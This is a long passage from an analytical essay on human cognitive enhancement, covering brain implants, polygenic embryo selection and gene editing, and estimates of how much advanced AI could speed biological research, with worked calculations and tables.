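A published survey counted 67 people who had received an implanted brain-computer interface by the end of 2023. Adding Neuralink's participants brings the total to about a hundred. This excludes deep brain stimulators for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, which are far more common. The trials enrol people with paralysis or speech loss, not healthy volunteers. The best-known exception is the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his brain in 2014 so that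 he could record his own speech signals, not to improve his cognition. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed most of the hardware.

### How quickly the tools improve

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and plotted how many neurons each had recorded at once. The number had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 25 years.

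Human implants have kept roughly to that pace or slightly exceeded it. The first BrainGate participant had an array of 96 recording electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first participant had 1,024 in 2024. The number of electrodes therefore doubled every 5.9 years, although one electrode may pick up several neurons or none. Optical methods have advanced much faster. By 2021 researchers had recorded about a million neurons at once in mice with a microscope, but the method needs a window in the skull and neurons that make a fluorescent protein, so it doesn't carry over easily to people.

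The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If the number that can be recorded starts at 1,000 and doubles every seven years, recording them all would take more than 180 years. Nobody knows how many an enhancement device would need, and it could be far fewer. Recording capacity has grown at a steady, measurable exponential rate, but the tools have so far produced no verified cognitive gain in healthy people. It would be a mistake to forecast cognitive gains from the growth in recording capacity.

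### Ten bits per second

Part of Musk's case for implants is that people take in and send out information more slowly than computers, and that a direct connection would remove this bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that the bottleneck is in the brain, so a faster connection would not help.

Zheng and Meister start by estimating how much information people's behaviour contains. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They got similar results for video games, solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and memorising packs of cards. The card result matters most because memorising hardly involves the hands. If slow fingers were the problem, people should take in cards much faster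 than they type. The senses collect something like a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. So an implant could deliver information quickly, but the brain would still be slow to use it.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body. Someone walking over rough ground, for example, makes constant small corrections that don't show up in a count of deliberate choices. This is a good objection to the claim that the whole brain runs at 10 bits per second, but it does less to defend the case for implants, because the people who want them hope to speed up deliberate thought.

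A second reply is that the limit may depend on the channel people learned with. Nobody has grown up with an implant, and a child's brain might learn to use one in ways an adult's can't. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, hopes for something like this. No evidence yet supports it or rules it out.

The third reply seems the strongest. The 10-bit limit concerns information going in and out, and intelligence is mostly about what happens in between. Stephen Hawking communicated at about 15 words a minute with his computer, and at about one word a minute late in his life, but he did not become less intelligent as he slowed down. An implant that improved memory or reasoning directly wouldn't have to move information faster. But this reply applies only to devices that stimulate the brain. The objection still stands for interfaces that only read from it, which have the impressive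 records.

Neuralink's results could test Zheng and Meister's claim that the limit is in the brain. If they are right, cursor speeds should level off near the speed of a good mouse user, however many electrodes the company adds. If speeds keep climbing to 30 or 50 bits per second, Zheng and Meister are wrong about at least this kind of task. Even then, a very fast cursor would be a better tool rather than a gain in unaided ability.

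### What the companies promise

Venture capital investment in neurotechnology rose from $293 million to $2.3 billion over the decade to 2025, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. Some of that money is for companies with goals beyond medicine.

- Neuralink has the largest gap between its stated purpose and its trials. Musk says the implants should help humanity keep pace with superintelligent AI. The company has shown that paralysed people can control computers and a robotic arm. According to the Mint column, comments by its own head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, suggest that the technology Wang is waiting for may not work as he imagines.
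- Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It wants to connect people to AI without putting electrodes into brain tissue, by using molecules that interact with neurons and ultrasound to carry the signals. It launched without results in people.
- Nia Therapeutics is the only one of the three working on memory. Its co-founder Dan Rizzuto has described its vision as augmenting "human cognitive performance through integration with advanced AI". In its March 2026 announcement, Nia Therapeutics promised something more modest, a treatment that restores the ability to form new memories after brain injury.

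Nia grew out of the closed-loop research. Its chief executive, Michael Kahana, is an author of all three closed-loop papers above and has a financial interest in the method working, so the company's claims deserve scrutiny. ChemDiv's *Nia Therapeutics Wins FDA Breakthrough Nod for Memory Loss Neuromod System* repeats the company's figure of a 19% improvement in recall, from a randomised, sham-controlled study of epilepsy patients with past brain injuries. That study used hospital electrodes rather than Nia's own implant, which has been tested in three sheep, according to Medical Device Network. The company still has to ask the FDA for permission to try the implant in a person.

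## Genetic selection and editing: larger predicted gains with a delay of a generation

Genetic methods select or edit the DNA a child inherits, whereas drugs, training and implants try to improve a brain that has already grown. The predicted gains from genetic methods are larger than any the other techniques have delivered. Couples having fertility treatment can already pay a company to rank their embryos by expected IQ. Nobody has measured the result in a grown child, so the gains are still predictions, though the evidence for them is better than for most predictions in this field.

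Nucleus Genomics, one of the companies selling embryo rankings, put up posters in the New York subway that read "IQ is 50% genetic". That figure is a heritability, the share of the IQ differences within a population that comes from genetic differences. It doesn't mean that half of any one person's IQ comes from genes. Heritability limits how much choosing among embryos can raise IQ, and the gain also depends on how accurately a test can predict IQ from an embryo's DNA.

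### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, the places where people's DNA commonly differs. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people.
2. For each variant, they estimate how much higher or lower people score, on average, for each copy they carry (0, 1 or 2).
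3. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a statistical model divides the credit among them.
4. For a new person or embryo, they multiply each estimate by the number of copies and add up the results.

Someone with two copies of a variant worth +0.2 points per copy and one copy of a variant worth −0.1 has a running total of +0.3. Nucleus's intelligence model covers about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

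Researchers rate a polygenic score by R², the share of the variance in test results that it explains. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports an R² of up to 18% for cognitive and educational outcomes among unrelated people. Parents choosing an embryo need the R² among siblings instead, because their embryos are siblings.

### Why siblings are harder to tell apart

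Siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. A couple's children all have the same expected genetic value, the average of the two parents, and differ only because each egg and sperm carries a random half of a parent's DNA. The geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. This applies to height as much as to intelligence.

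Scores for intelligence also reflect upbringing, because parents who carry variants associated with high test scores may also give their children a more stimulating home. A score built from unrelated people mixes this influence with that of the person's own genes. Sibling studies largely separate the two, since siblings share a home and chance decides which of them gets which variants. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, an opinion piece by a geneticist, nevertheless calls them nearly impossible to disentangle. Any differences the score still predicts between siblings reflect its direct effect, which is what matters for choosing an embryo.

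Studies disagree about how much of the scores' predictive power reflects direct genetic effects. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, from researchers at King's College London, found that about half of it came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less of their predictive power when siblings were compared.

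Two other results are more favourable. *Random Genetic Variation Links Personality to Earnings and Wealth* (2026) separates the effects of people's own cognitive scores and their parents' scores. For cognitive test results, the coefficient was 0.105 for the person's own score and 0.014 for the parents', which could be chance. For years of education, the parents' coefficient was about a third of the person's own. Herasight, another company that sells embryo ranking, found that its score's effect among siblings was 88% as large as among unrelated people. Herasight had left data on years of education out of the score because they predict less well within families, which may explain part of the disagreement.

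### The expected gain from choosing among embryos

Three steps lead from a score's accuracy to a gain in IQ points.

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so a score that explains a share R² of the variance through direct effects gives predictions with a standard deviation of 15 × √R² across the population.
2. Among siblings the variance is half as large, so the standard deviation of the predictions is 15 × √(R²/2).
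3. The highest of n random draws lies on average i(n) standard deviations above the mean. This is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over the average one is therefore

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 IQ points. An R² of 0.20 gives about 7 points.

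| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 3 points at an R² of 0.10, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. Better scores also bring diminishing returns, since doubling R² raises the gain by only 41%.

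The formula explains most of the difference between two well-known estimates. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. A simulation of 10 million couples on a personal blog, Interweave Consulting (2016), found an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. It assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which corresponds to a score with an R² of 0.50, one that captures nearly everything genes contribute.

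*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points using the scores available at the time. For five embryos, that implies an R² of about 0.04. This doesn't contradict the other estimate, which describes what selection could do with nearly perfect knowledge rather than what it could do in 2019.

### The newest figures

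Scores have improved a lot since 2019, at least by the companies' own measurements. The last column applies the formula to ten embryos.

| Estimate | R² through direct effects | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Public score of 2022, as Gusev reports it | 0.049 | 3.6 points |
| Gusev's ceiling for any such score | 0.14 | 6.1 points |
| Herasight, on the test as taken | 0.126 | 5.8 points |
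| Herasight, corrected for test error | 0.208 | 7.4 points |
| Nucleus, corrected for test error | 0.19 | 7.1 points |

Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British research database, and excluded all siblings from the data it used to build the score. It found a similar result in 736 American pairs aged 9 and 10. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, also from UK Biobank.

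Correcting for test error makes a big difference. UK Biobank's reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people's scores on repeat tests correlate at only about 0.6. That noise weakens the test's correlation with everything else, including a polygenic score. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of this reliability estimates the correlation with an error-free test. The correction is reasonable, since parents care more about a child's ability than about a score on a short quiz, but it assumes that whatever the quiz measures consistently is general ability. Herasight checked this assumption by combining eight tests into one measure of *g*, and the correlation was 0.44, against 0.46 from the correction.

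The correction may also explain how the companies exceeded Gusev's ceiling of 0.14. He took that figure from a 2022 sibling study that used uncorrected test results, and Herasight's uncorrected figure is below it. The ceiling is also disputed. Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Sasha Gusev* describes the objection that the 2022 study filled in siblings' missing genetic data with a method designed for unrelated people. The preprint behind that objection, *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, reportedly found that intelligence looks much like height once this problem is fixed.

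Outsiders cannot recompute Herasight's figure because the company has not published the weights in its score. The evidence reasonably supports an R² between 0.10 and 0.20, which implies a predicted gain of 5 to 7 points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos.

### What lowers the gain in practice

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many get only two or three viable embryos per cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). With three embryos and an R² between 0.10 and 0.20, the expected gain is about 3 to 4 IQ points.

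The top-scoring embryo may also die in the freezer, fail to implant or miscarry, and the couple then has to use the next one. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis of the techniques of 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the scores of the time would gain about 3 points. When it modelled these losses in two real groups of patients, who also had fewer eggs, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other. If patients lose embryos at the same rate today, a predicted gain of 7 points would shrink to about 1 to 1.5.

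Parents usually care about more than IQ. If a couple gives equal weight to five unrelated scores, say for IQ and four diseases, the IQ gain shrinks by a factor of √5, from 7 points to about 3.

A randomised trial could measure the real gain. Researchers would randomly assign each couple to have either their top-scoring embryo or any healthy one implanted, then test the children years later. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 140 children in each group, and detecting 1.5 points would take nearly 1,600. Until someone runs such a trial, the sibling studies are the best available evidence. They show that the scores predict which naturally conceived sibling will do better on tests, which is nearly the same question, but they can't show what happens after embryos go through selection.

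### Repeated selection in cells

The main limit on selection is the supply of eggs. If laboratories could turn skin cells into stem cells and those into eggs, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests this would yield gains of one to two standard deviations. The upper end looks too high for IQ alone, since selecting among 500 embryos with a predictor that explains 20% of the variance in IQ would gain about 14 points, or just under one standard deviation.

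Repeated selection goes further by breeding several generations in the lab, with no one born in between. Researchers would fertilise eggs in a dish, pick the top-scoring embryos, turn their cells into stem cells, make new eggs and sperm from those, and cross them with cells from other top-scoring families. Each round might take a month or two, compared with 25 to 30 years for a human generation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes a hypothetical dozen rounds in perhaps a year.

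With ten embryos per family and an R² of 0.10, the first round of selection adds about 5 points. Five rounds would add 26 if each added as much as the first, but later rounds would add less, because selection uses up genetic variation and each round breaks up some of the neighbouring stretches of DNA that the score relies on to detect the variants that matter. If each round added a fifth less than the one before, five rounds would give about 17 points. Beyond a few standard deviations, the forecast is hardly more than a guess, because the scores come from people in the ordinary range and nobody knows whether the variants' small effects keep adding up outside it.

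Repeated embryo selection needs a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which does not yet exist. Researchers have bred mice this way, but there is no public record of a human birth from such eggs. Even with a working method, each round could add mutations or chemical marks on the DNA that harm development, and finding out might take years of animal research. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that the technique was more than ten years away and that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million, but warned that stem cell research has no steady trend to forecast from.

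### Editing embryos

Gene editing changes DNA directly. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen sequence, which the enzyme cuts or rewrites. The gain would not depend on how many embryos a couple had, and editing could add variants that neither parent carries.

Each edit would raise IQ only slightly. If 10,000 equally common variants with equal effects accounted for half the variance in IQ, changing one copy of one variant would add 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would take 100 correct edits. Real effects are unequal, so the best edits would add more than 0.15 points and most would add less.

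Nobody knows which 100 edits to make, either. A polygenic score can use any variant in a stretch of DNA that people inherit together, because all of them predict the outcome about equally well, but an editor has to change the one that causes it. When geneticists enlarged their sample from about 270,000 people to over 430,000, the number of common variants associated with cognitive ability rose from 385 to 608, but most of these show only roughly where the causal variant is. If one guess in three were right and the wrong edits did nothing, 100 edits would add 5 points.

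The same geneticists found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants are associated with lower cognitive ability. Repairing one of these variants could help a carrier more than editing any common variant would, though it would be closer to treatment than to enhancement.

Editing also carries risks that selection doesn't. The enzyme can cut in the wrong place. It can also act after the embryo has started dividing, which leaves some cells edited and others not, and a test on a few cells can miss this. Each extra edit adds to the risk, and editing for IQ would involve dozens or hundreds of genes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins after editing one gene in their embryos in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

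### Editing adult brains

Editing the neurons of living adults is the only genetic method that would not require waiting for a child to grow up, but it is also the least developed. Doctors made a custom gene-editing treatment for one infant in months, but it corrected a single mutation in the liver, which is far easier to reach than the brain.

A gene editor for the brain would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules out of brain tissue, and then enter a large share of the brain's neurons. In blood diseases, doctors can edit a few stem cells and let them multiply, but neurons don't divide. Modified viruses can carry editors into the brain, but they can't carry much genetic material, and the immune system tends to attack a second dose. The editor would also have to make many changes in each cell.

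Even perfect delivery might bring only a modest gain in adults, because many of the variants probably act while the brain is developing. The 100 correct edits that add 15 points in an embryo would add 3 points in an adult if half of the effect were still available and the editor reached 40% of the neurons. That is the same as the rough estimate for a dose of methylphenidate. Both fractions are illustrative assumptions that no trial has measured, and nobody has verified a cognitive gain from editing in healthy people.

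### Companies and regulators in late 2026

Doctors have been able to test embryos for extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases for more than two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, but ranking embryos by predicted IQ is much newer. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, describes Herasight as screening for health risks and for traits such as height, longevity and IQ. Another company, Heliospect, promises a gain of more than six IQ points, according to Truthout. Orchid screens embryos for disease and denies screening them for intelligence. One patient told CBS News that she had spent about $10,000 on Nucleus's screening (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

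Nucleus has made the boldest claims. On 18 September 2026, its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced a set of models called Vitruvian and said its intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to the company's white paper, 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest and the lowest of ten embryos. Without the predictions, a couple would not know which embryo ranked lowest, so the useful comparison is with an average embryo. The white paper puts that gain at about 7 points, and the formula gives the same number.

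A week earlier, the American advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, had recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could identify which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal, and no ruling had been reported by early November. The watchdog's objection is sound even if the 7-point figure is right. If siblings' true IQs correlate at 0.5, a typical value, and the score has an R² of 0.19, the higher-scoring of two siblings has the higher IQ about 64% of the time. The top scorer among ten has the highest IQ only about one time in four. Karavani and colleagues found that in large families, the child with the top score for height was usually not the tallest, even though scores predict height better than IQ.

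In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, called polygenic embryo screening a "nascent and unproven technology" and said clinics should not offer it yet. Their view doesn't bind clinics, and the United States has no general ban. Britain prohibits choosing embryos for physical or cognitive traits, according to Exame. Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are split on the matter.

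The law on editing is stricter. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2015, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it and has kept renewing the ban in annual spending laws.

### The generation delay

Any method that works on embryos takes about 25 years to add to adult ability. For example, a child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen in 2026 turns 25 in 2052. Researchers could test the child at 10 and have a good idea of the gain by 2037, because scores at that age predict adult scores fairly well.

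The first row of the table describes something companies already sell. The starting dates in the other rows are assumptions, not forecasts.

| Technique | Starts to work | Children tested at 10 | First adults aged 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos | 2026 | 2037 | 2052 |
| Choosing among hundreds | 2035 | 2046 | 2061 |
| Repeated selection in cells | 2040 | 2051 | 2066 |
| Editing adult brains | 2040 | Not needed | 2040 or soon after |

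The delay also limits the benefit of faster research. If choosing among hundreds of embryos needs nine more years of laboratory work, as in the table, and that work went ten times faster, the technique would be ready in late 2027 instead of 2035, and the first adults born from it would appear in 2053 instead of 2061. The laboratory stage would shrink by a factor of 10, but the whole wait would shrink only from 35 years to 27, a factor of 1.3. Counting people as adults at 18 would shorten both waits by seven years but change the overall factor only slightly.

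The population average takes longer still to change. About 2.8% of American babies born in 2024 came from IVF, according to Exame. If selection had added 5 points to each of those babies' scores, that year's average would have risen by 0.14 points. One birth year is about a fiftieth of the adult population, so the adult average would rise by about 0.003 points when those children grew up.

### Objections and replies

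Polygenic scores work best for people who resemble those in the original data, who are mostly of European ancestry. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* lists this poor portability as a weakness of the scores, along with their poor predictions for individuals. Neighbouring variants are inherited together in different patterns in different populations, so a variant that signals a nearby causal variant in one population may not do so in another. In Herasight's American data, the effect was 66% as large in African Americans as in European Americans and 59% as large in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian group had only 136 people. At those ratios, a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to 4.8 for African Americans and 4.3 for East Asian Americans. Supporters attribute the gap to a shortage of data, which larger studies of other populations could fix. That is probably right, but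 until someone does those studies, the technique will benefit families of European descent most.

A second worry is that selecting for IQ might also select for unwanted traits, since autism and anorexia share some genetic influences with higher cognitive ability. Herasight tested its score against 20 psychological traits in children and found mostly good links, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, and no significant link with autism. But the test compared children from different families, so better homes could explain some of the benefits. Gusev notes that in UK Biobank, the direct effects of variants on IQ correlated at −0.59 with the effects of the same variants in parents. If this correlation were real, part of a gain from selection might reverse in the next generation. He suspects unknown errors in the data instead, which is also a reason for caution about the scores.

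The evolutionary argument against easy gains from drugs applies only weakly to embryo selection, because the couple could have had the chosen embryo anyway.

On safety, defenders of embryo selection say that it changes no DNA and that most users are having IVF anyway. This argument holds for those users, but a fertile woman who has IVF only to raise her child's IQ takes on hormone injections, an operation to collect her eggs and a real chance of not having a baby, for a gain that might be 1 or 2 points. The usual safety argument for editing is that doctors can check an embryo's DNA before implanting it, but this does not work well when cells within the embryo have different DNA.

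An article in Truthout warns that only the wealthy will be able to select embryos, and that ranking embryos sets a standard for a good life that devalues disabled people. Public funding could address the first concern. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the extra cost in 2016 at $1,500 plus $200 per embryo for someone already having IVF, so most of the expense is the IVF itself, and a health service could pay for both. Governments may not want to, and a ban would leave the practice to people who can afford to travel. At present the gains are too small, and the users too few, to create a cognitive elite, but repeated selection could create one if it worked and only a few hundred families could pay for it. Making the test free would not address the concern about disabled people, because it would still rank embryos in the same way.

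## How advanced AI could shorten the path

Making laboratory work ten times faster would bring forward the first adults selected from among hundreds of embryos by only eight years, because children would still take as long to grow up. People who forecast an AI-driven boom in biology expect far more, a century of progress in a decade, and some of them include the brain. Whether that progress would raise healthy people's test scores depends on how much of the work is thinking, which AI could speed up, and how much is waiting.

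### The forecast of a compressed century

The best-known version of this argument is in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can direct experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants. The AI's owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expects biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the first 5 to 10 years after such an AI exists.

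Amodei pictures advanced AI as a virtual biologist that chooses the experiments, invents new measuring methods and tells people in the laboratory what to do next. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much when the data are poor, but he thinks they are wrong to see it only as a better way to analyse data.

He applies the same figures to neuroscience. AI could find new drugs through ordinary chemistry and genetics, and help build finer tools for recording and controlling neurons. Artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, so studying them could explain how circuits of real neurons compute. AI could also improve behavioural treatments, for instance by coaching people based on how they work. Coaching looks like the weakest of the four routes for raising intelligence, since decades of brain training have not produced gains that transfer, and a coach who is always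 at hand is an external tool that doesn't raise the person's own intelligence.

Amodei is vaguer about healthy minds than about disease, and he gives no figure for how much they could improve. He expects many more drugs like caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin, and thinks it is probably possible to improve various cognitive functions across the board. He also hopes, with less confidence, that researchers could return the adult brain to a more plastic state, in which it reshapes itself more easily. At the old pace of drug enhancement, about 0.03 IQ points a year, a compressed century would add about 3 points. A much larger gain would require AI to find methods that work much better than the old ones, not just repeat past progress ten times faster.

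Amodei has kept to the forecast since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. In August he repeated his forecast of a tenfold speed-up in a post described in Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

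In a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems in less than 10 years. His list did not include enhancing healthy people. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*, the 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first. The newer claim is stronger because it omits that condition, and he made it to people he wanted to buy shares.

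MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also reach "a century in a decade", but for technology as a whole and based on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. Progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort, because researchers use up the easy ideas and get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need total research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their cautious scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, a total increase of about ten-million-fold.

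That leaves a lot of room for error. Even after allowing for slow experiments, they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But that is an average over all fields. They say it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation moved fast enough, and they name human drug trials as something AI can't easily speed up. So their forecast could come true while cognitive enhancement continued at much the same pace as before.

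They also write that AI could compress decades of development into "years or months", so they are the best source for the most dramatic version of the hypothesis. Neither they nor Amodei predicts that people will become smarter within months.

### A few tools that drive the field

Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology because he guesses that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year. These discoveries are often tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene editor CRISPR and optogenetics, a technique that makes a neuron fire when light shines on it.

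He thinks more intelligence would produce such tools faster because the same few scientists tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Successful projects often began small and neglected, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many AI scientists could work on different ones at the same time.

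The last reason is the strongest. The CRISPR example is less convincing than it sounds, because progress during those 25 years also depended on experiments. Researchers had to show that the system defends bacteria against viruses, which they did in 2007, and then work out how its enzyme finds and cuts DNA, which they did in 2012. A smarter scientist might have done those experiments sooner but could not have skipped them. Repeated success is also ambiguous evidence, because a scientist with one famous discovery gets better students and equipment for the next.

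Amodei's argument also leaves out that better tools do not by themselves improve cognition. The number of electrodes in human implants has doubled roughly every six years without a verified cognitive gain in any healthy person. Optogenetics dates from 2005, and using it on a person would mean putting a foreign gene into their neurons. His argument is strongest for enhancement if better tools could reveal what to target. Nobody knows what makes one person's general intelligence factor higher than another's, so drug makers and implant designers have been guessing. A method that showed which circuits limit human reasoning would give them targets, and could affect the field much more than faster trial and error.

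### From an idea to a measured gain

A new brain drug goes through several stages before anyone can buy it. The years in the table are assumptions that add up to 12, within the 10 to 15 years that drug companies usually quote for a new medicine. The durations in the last column are real. The laboratory figures come from McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei published by Asimov Press, and the animal figure comes from Amodei.

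| Stage | Assumed years | Years AI could do ten times faster | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea: choosing a target in the brain | 2 | 2 | Reading, analysis and argument |
| Laboratory: making and testing compounds | 3 | 2 | Cloning DNA takes up to a week; human cells divide about once a day |
| Animals | 1 | 0 | Experiments take months or more |
| Human trials | 5 | 1 | Iclepertin patients took the drug for 12 weeks in phase 2 and up to 26 in phase 3, not counting recruitment |
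| Approval | 1 | 0 | The FDA aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it |

AI would do 5 of the 12 years' work in half a year. The other 7 years stay as they were, so the path takes 7.5 years. In general,

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the time that AI can shorten and s is how many times faster it does that share. Here p is 5/12, s is 10, and the speed-up is 1.6. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster processor helps when part of a program can't use it.

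Making the AI more capable barely changes the result. Even if it did its 5 years of work instantly, the path would still take 7 years, a speed-up of 1.7 times. A tenfold speed-up would require the part that AI cannot shorten to take less than 1.2 years.

Amodei thinks drug testing and approval could be faster. By his count, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks it should have taken about two. He imagines a drug that works really well taking about a year from start to finish. In his view, trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, and researchers need huge studies to tell a small benefit from chance.

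The arithmetic supports him here. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 (3 IQ points on a full test), a trial needs about 390 people in each group. For an effect size of 1 (15 points), it needs 16 in each group. If a team can recruit 50 volunteers a month, recruiting takes about 16 months for the small effect and less than three weeks for the large one. At that pace, a programme as large as iclepertin's, which had 1,835 patients, would take about three years to fill.

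But this only helps once someone has a drug that adds 15 points, and the best drug found in ninety years adds perhaps 3. Checking for harm doesn't get faster either. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works, and wait five years if the harm takes that long to appear.

People still have to start using the drug after approval. Amodei is optimistic about uptake because medicines generally reach patients once they exist, unlike some other technologies that work well. Students took modafinil for exams without regulatory approval for that use, so uptake is probably the smallest delay for pills, though it would be a serious one for surgery.

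The formula describes a single project, and a large part of the hope for AI is that many projects could run at once. If each candidate drug has a 5% chance of working, fifty independent candidates would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success in the same 12 years, even if no trial became shorter. This calculation depends on the candidates being independent, because fifty drugs based on the same mistaken idea about the brain would fail together. Iclepertin, bitopertin and luvadaxistat, for example, were all meant to boost the same receptor, and all three had disappointing results.

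### A thousand years in ten, but not a hundred in one

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in 1. These two views of the upper limit seem to contradict each other, because 1,000 years in 10 is the same average pace as 100 years in 1.

His explanation is latency, the time that experiments and hardware need however clever the people running them are. Many experiments can run side by side, so the delay need not grow with the amount of progress. In symbols,

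time = latency + progress ÷ throughput

Throughput is the number of years of progress, measured at the old pace, that arrive each year once results start to appear. With a latency of 5 years and a throughput of 250 (illustrative numbers, not Amodei's), a hundred years of progress would take 5 + 0.4 = 5.4 years, and a thousand would take 5 + 4 = 9 years. These results are consistent with both of his remarks.

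They would also fit a latency of 2 years and a throughput of 150, so we can't infer the length of the delay from the pair, only that he doesn't believe it is close to zero. The table keeps the throughput at 250 and varies the latency.

| Latency | Time for 20 years of progress | Time for 100 years | Time for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 11 months | 4.5 years |
| 5 years | 5.1 years | 5.4 years | 9 years |
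| 25 years | 25.1 years | 25.4 years | 29 years |

A technique with a latency of 25 years would take more than 20 years to deliver 20 years of progress. Projects already under way when the AI arrived would continue to deliver at the old pace, so progress wouldn't slow down, but the AI would make no visible difference for a generation.

In the middle row, the new work produces no gains for five years, then a century's worth in about five months. The compression factor is 18.5 when measured from the arrival of the AI, but someone who looked only at the gains would see a sudden jump. Gains can therefore come suddenly even after a long latency, provided that all the work starts together and finishes together.

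That proviso matters a lot. Amodei accepts that researchers need a minimum number of rounds, because some things can only be learned through repeated attempts. If the century's progress came in four rounds, each building on the last, the latency would count four times and the total would be 20.4 years. The extreme case is selecting embryos, studying the children, and then selecting better. I expect most of brain science to lie somewhere in between, and the number of rounds a technique needs probably matters as much as the length of each one.

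### How long each technique has to wait

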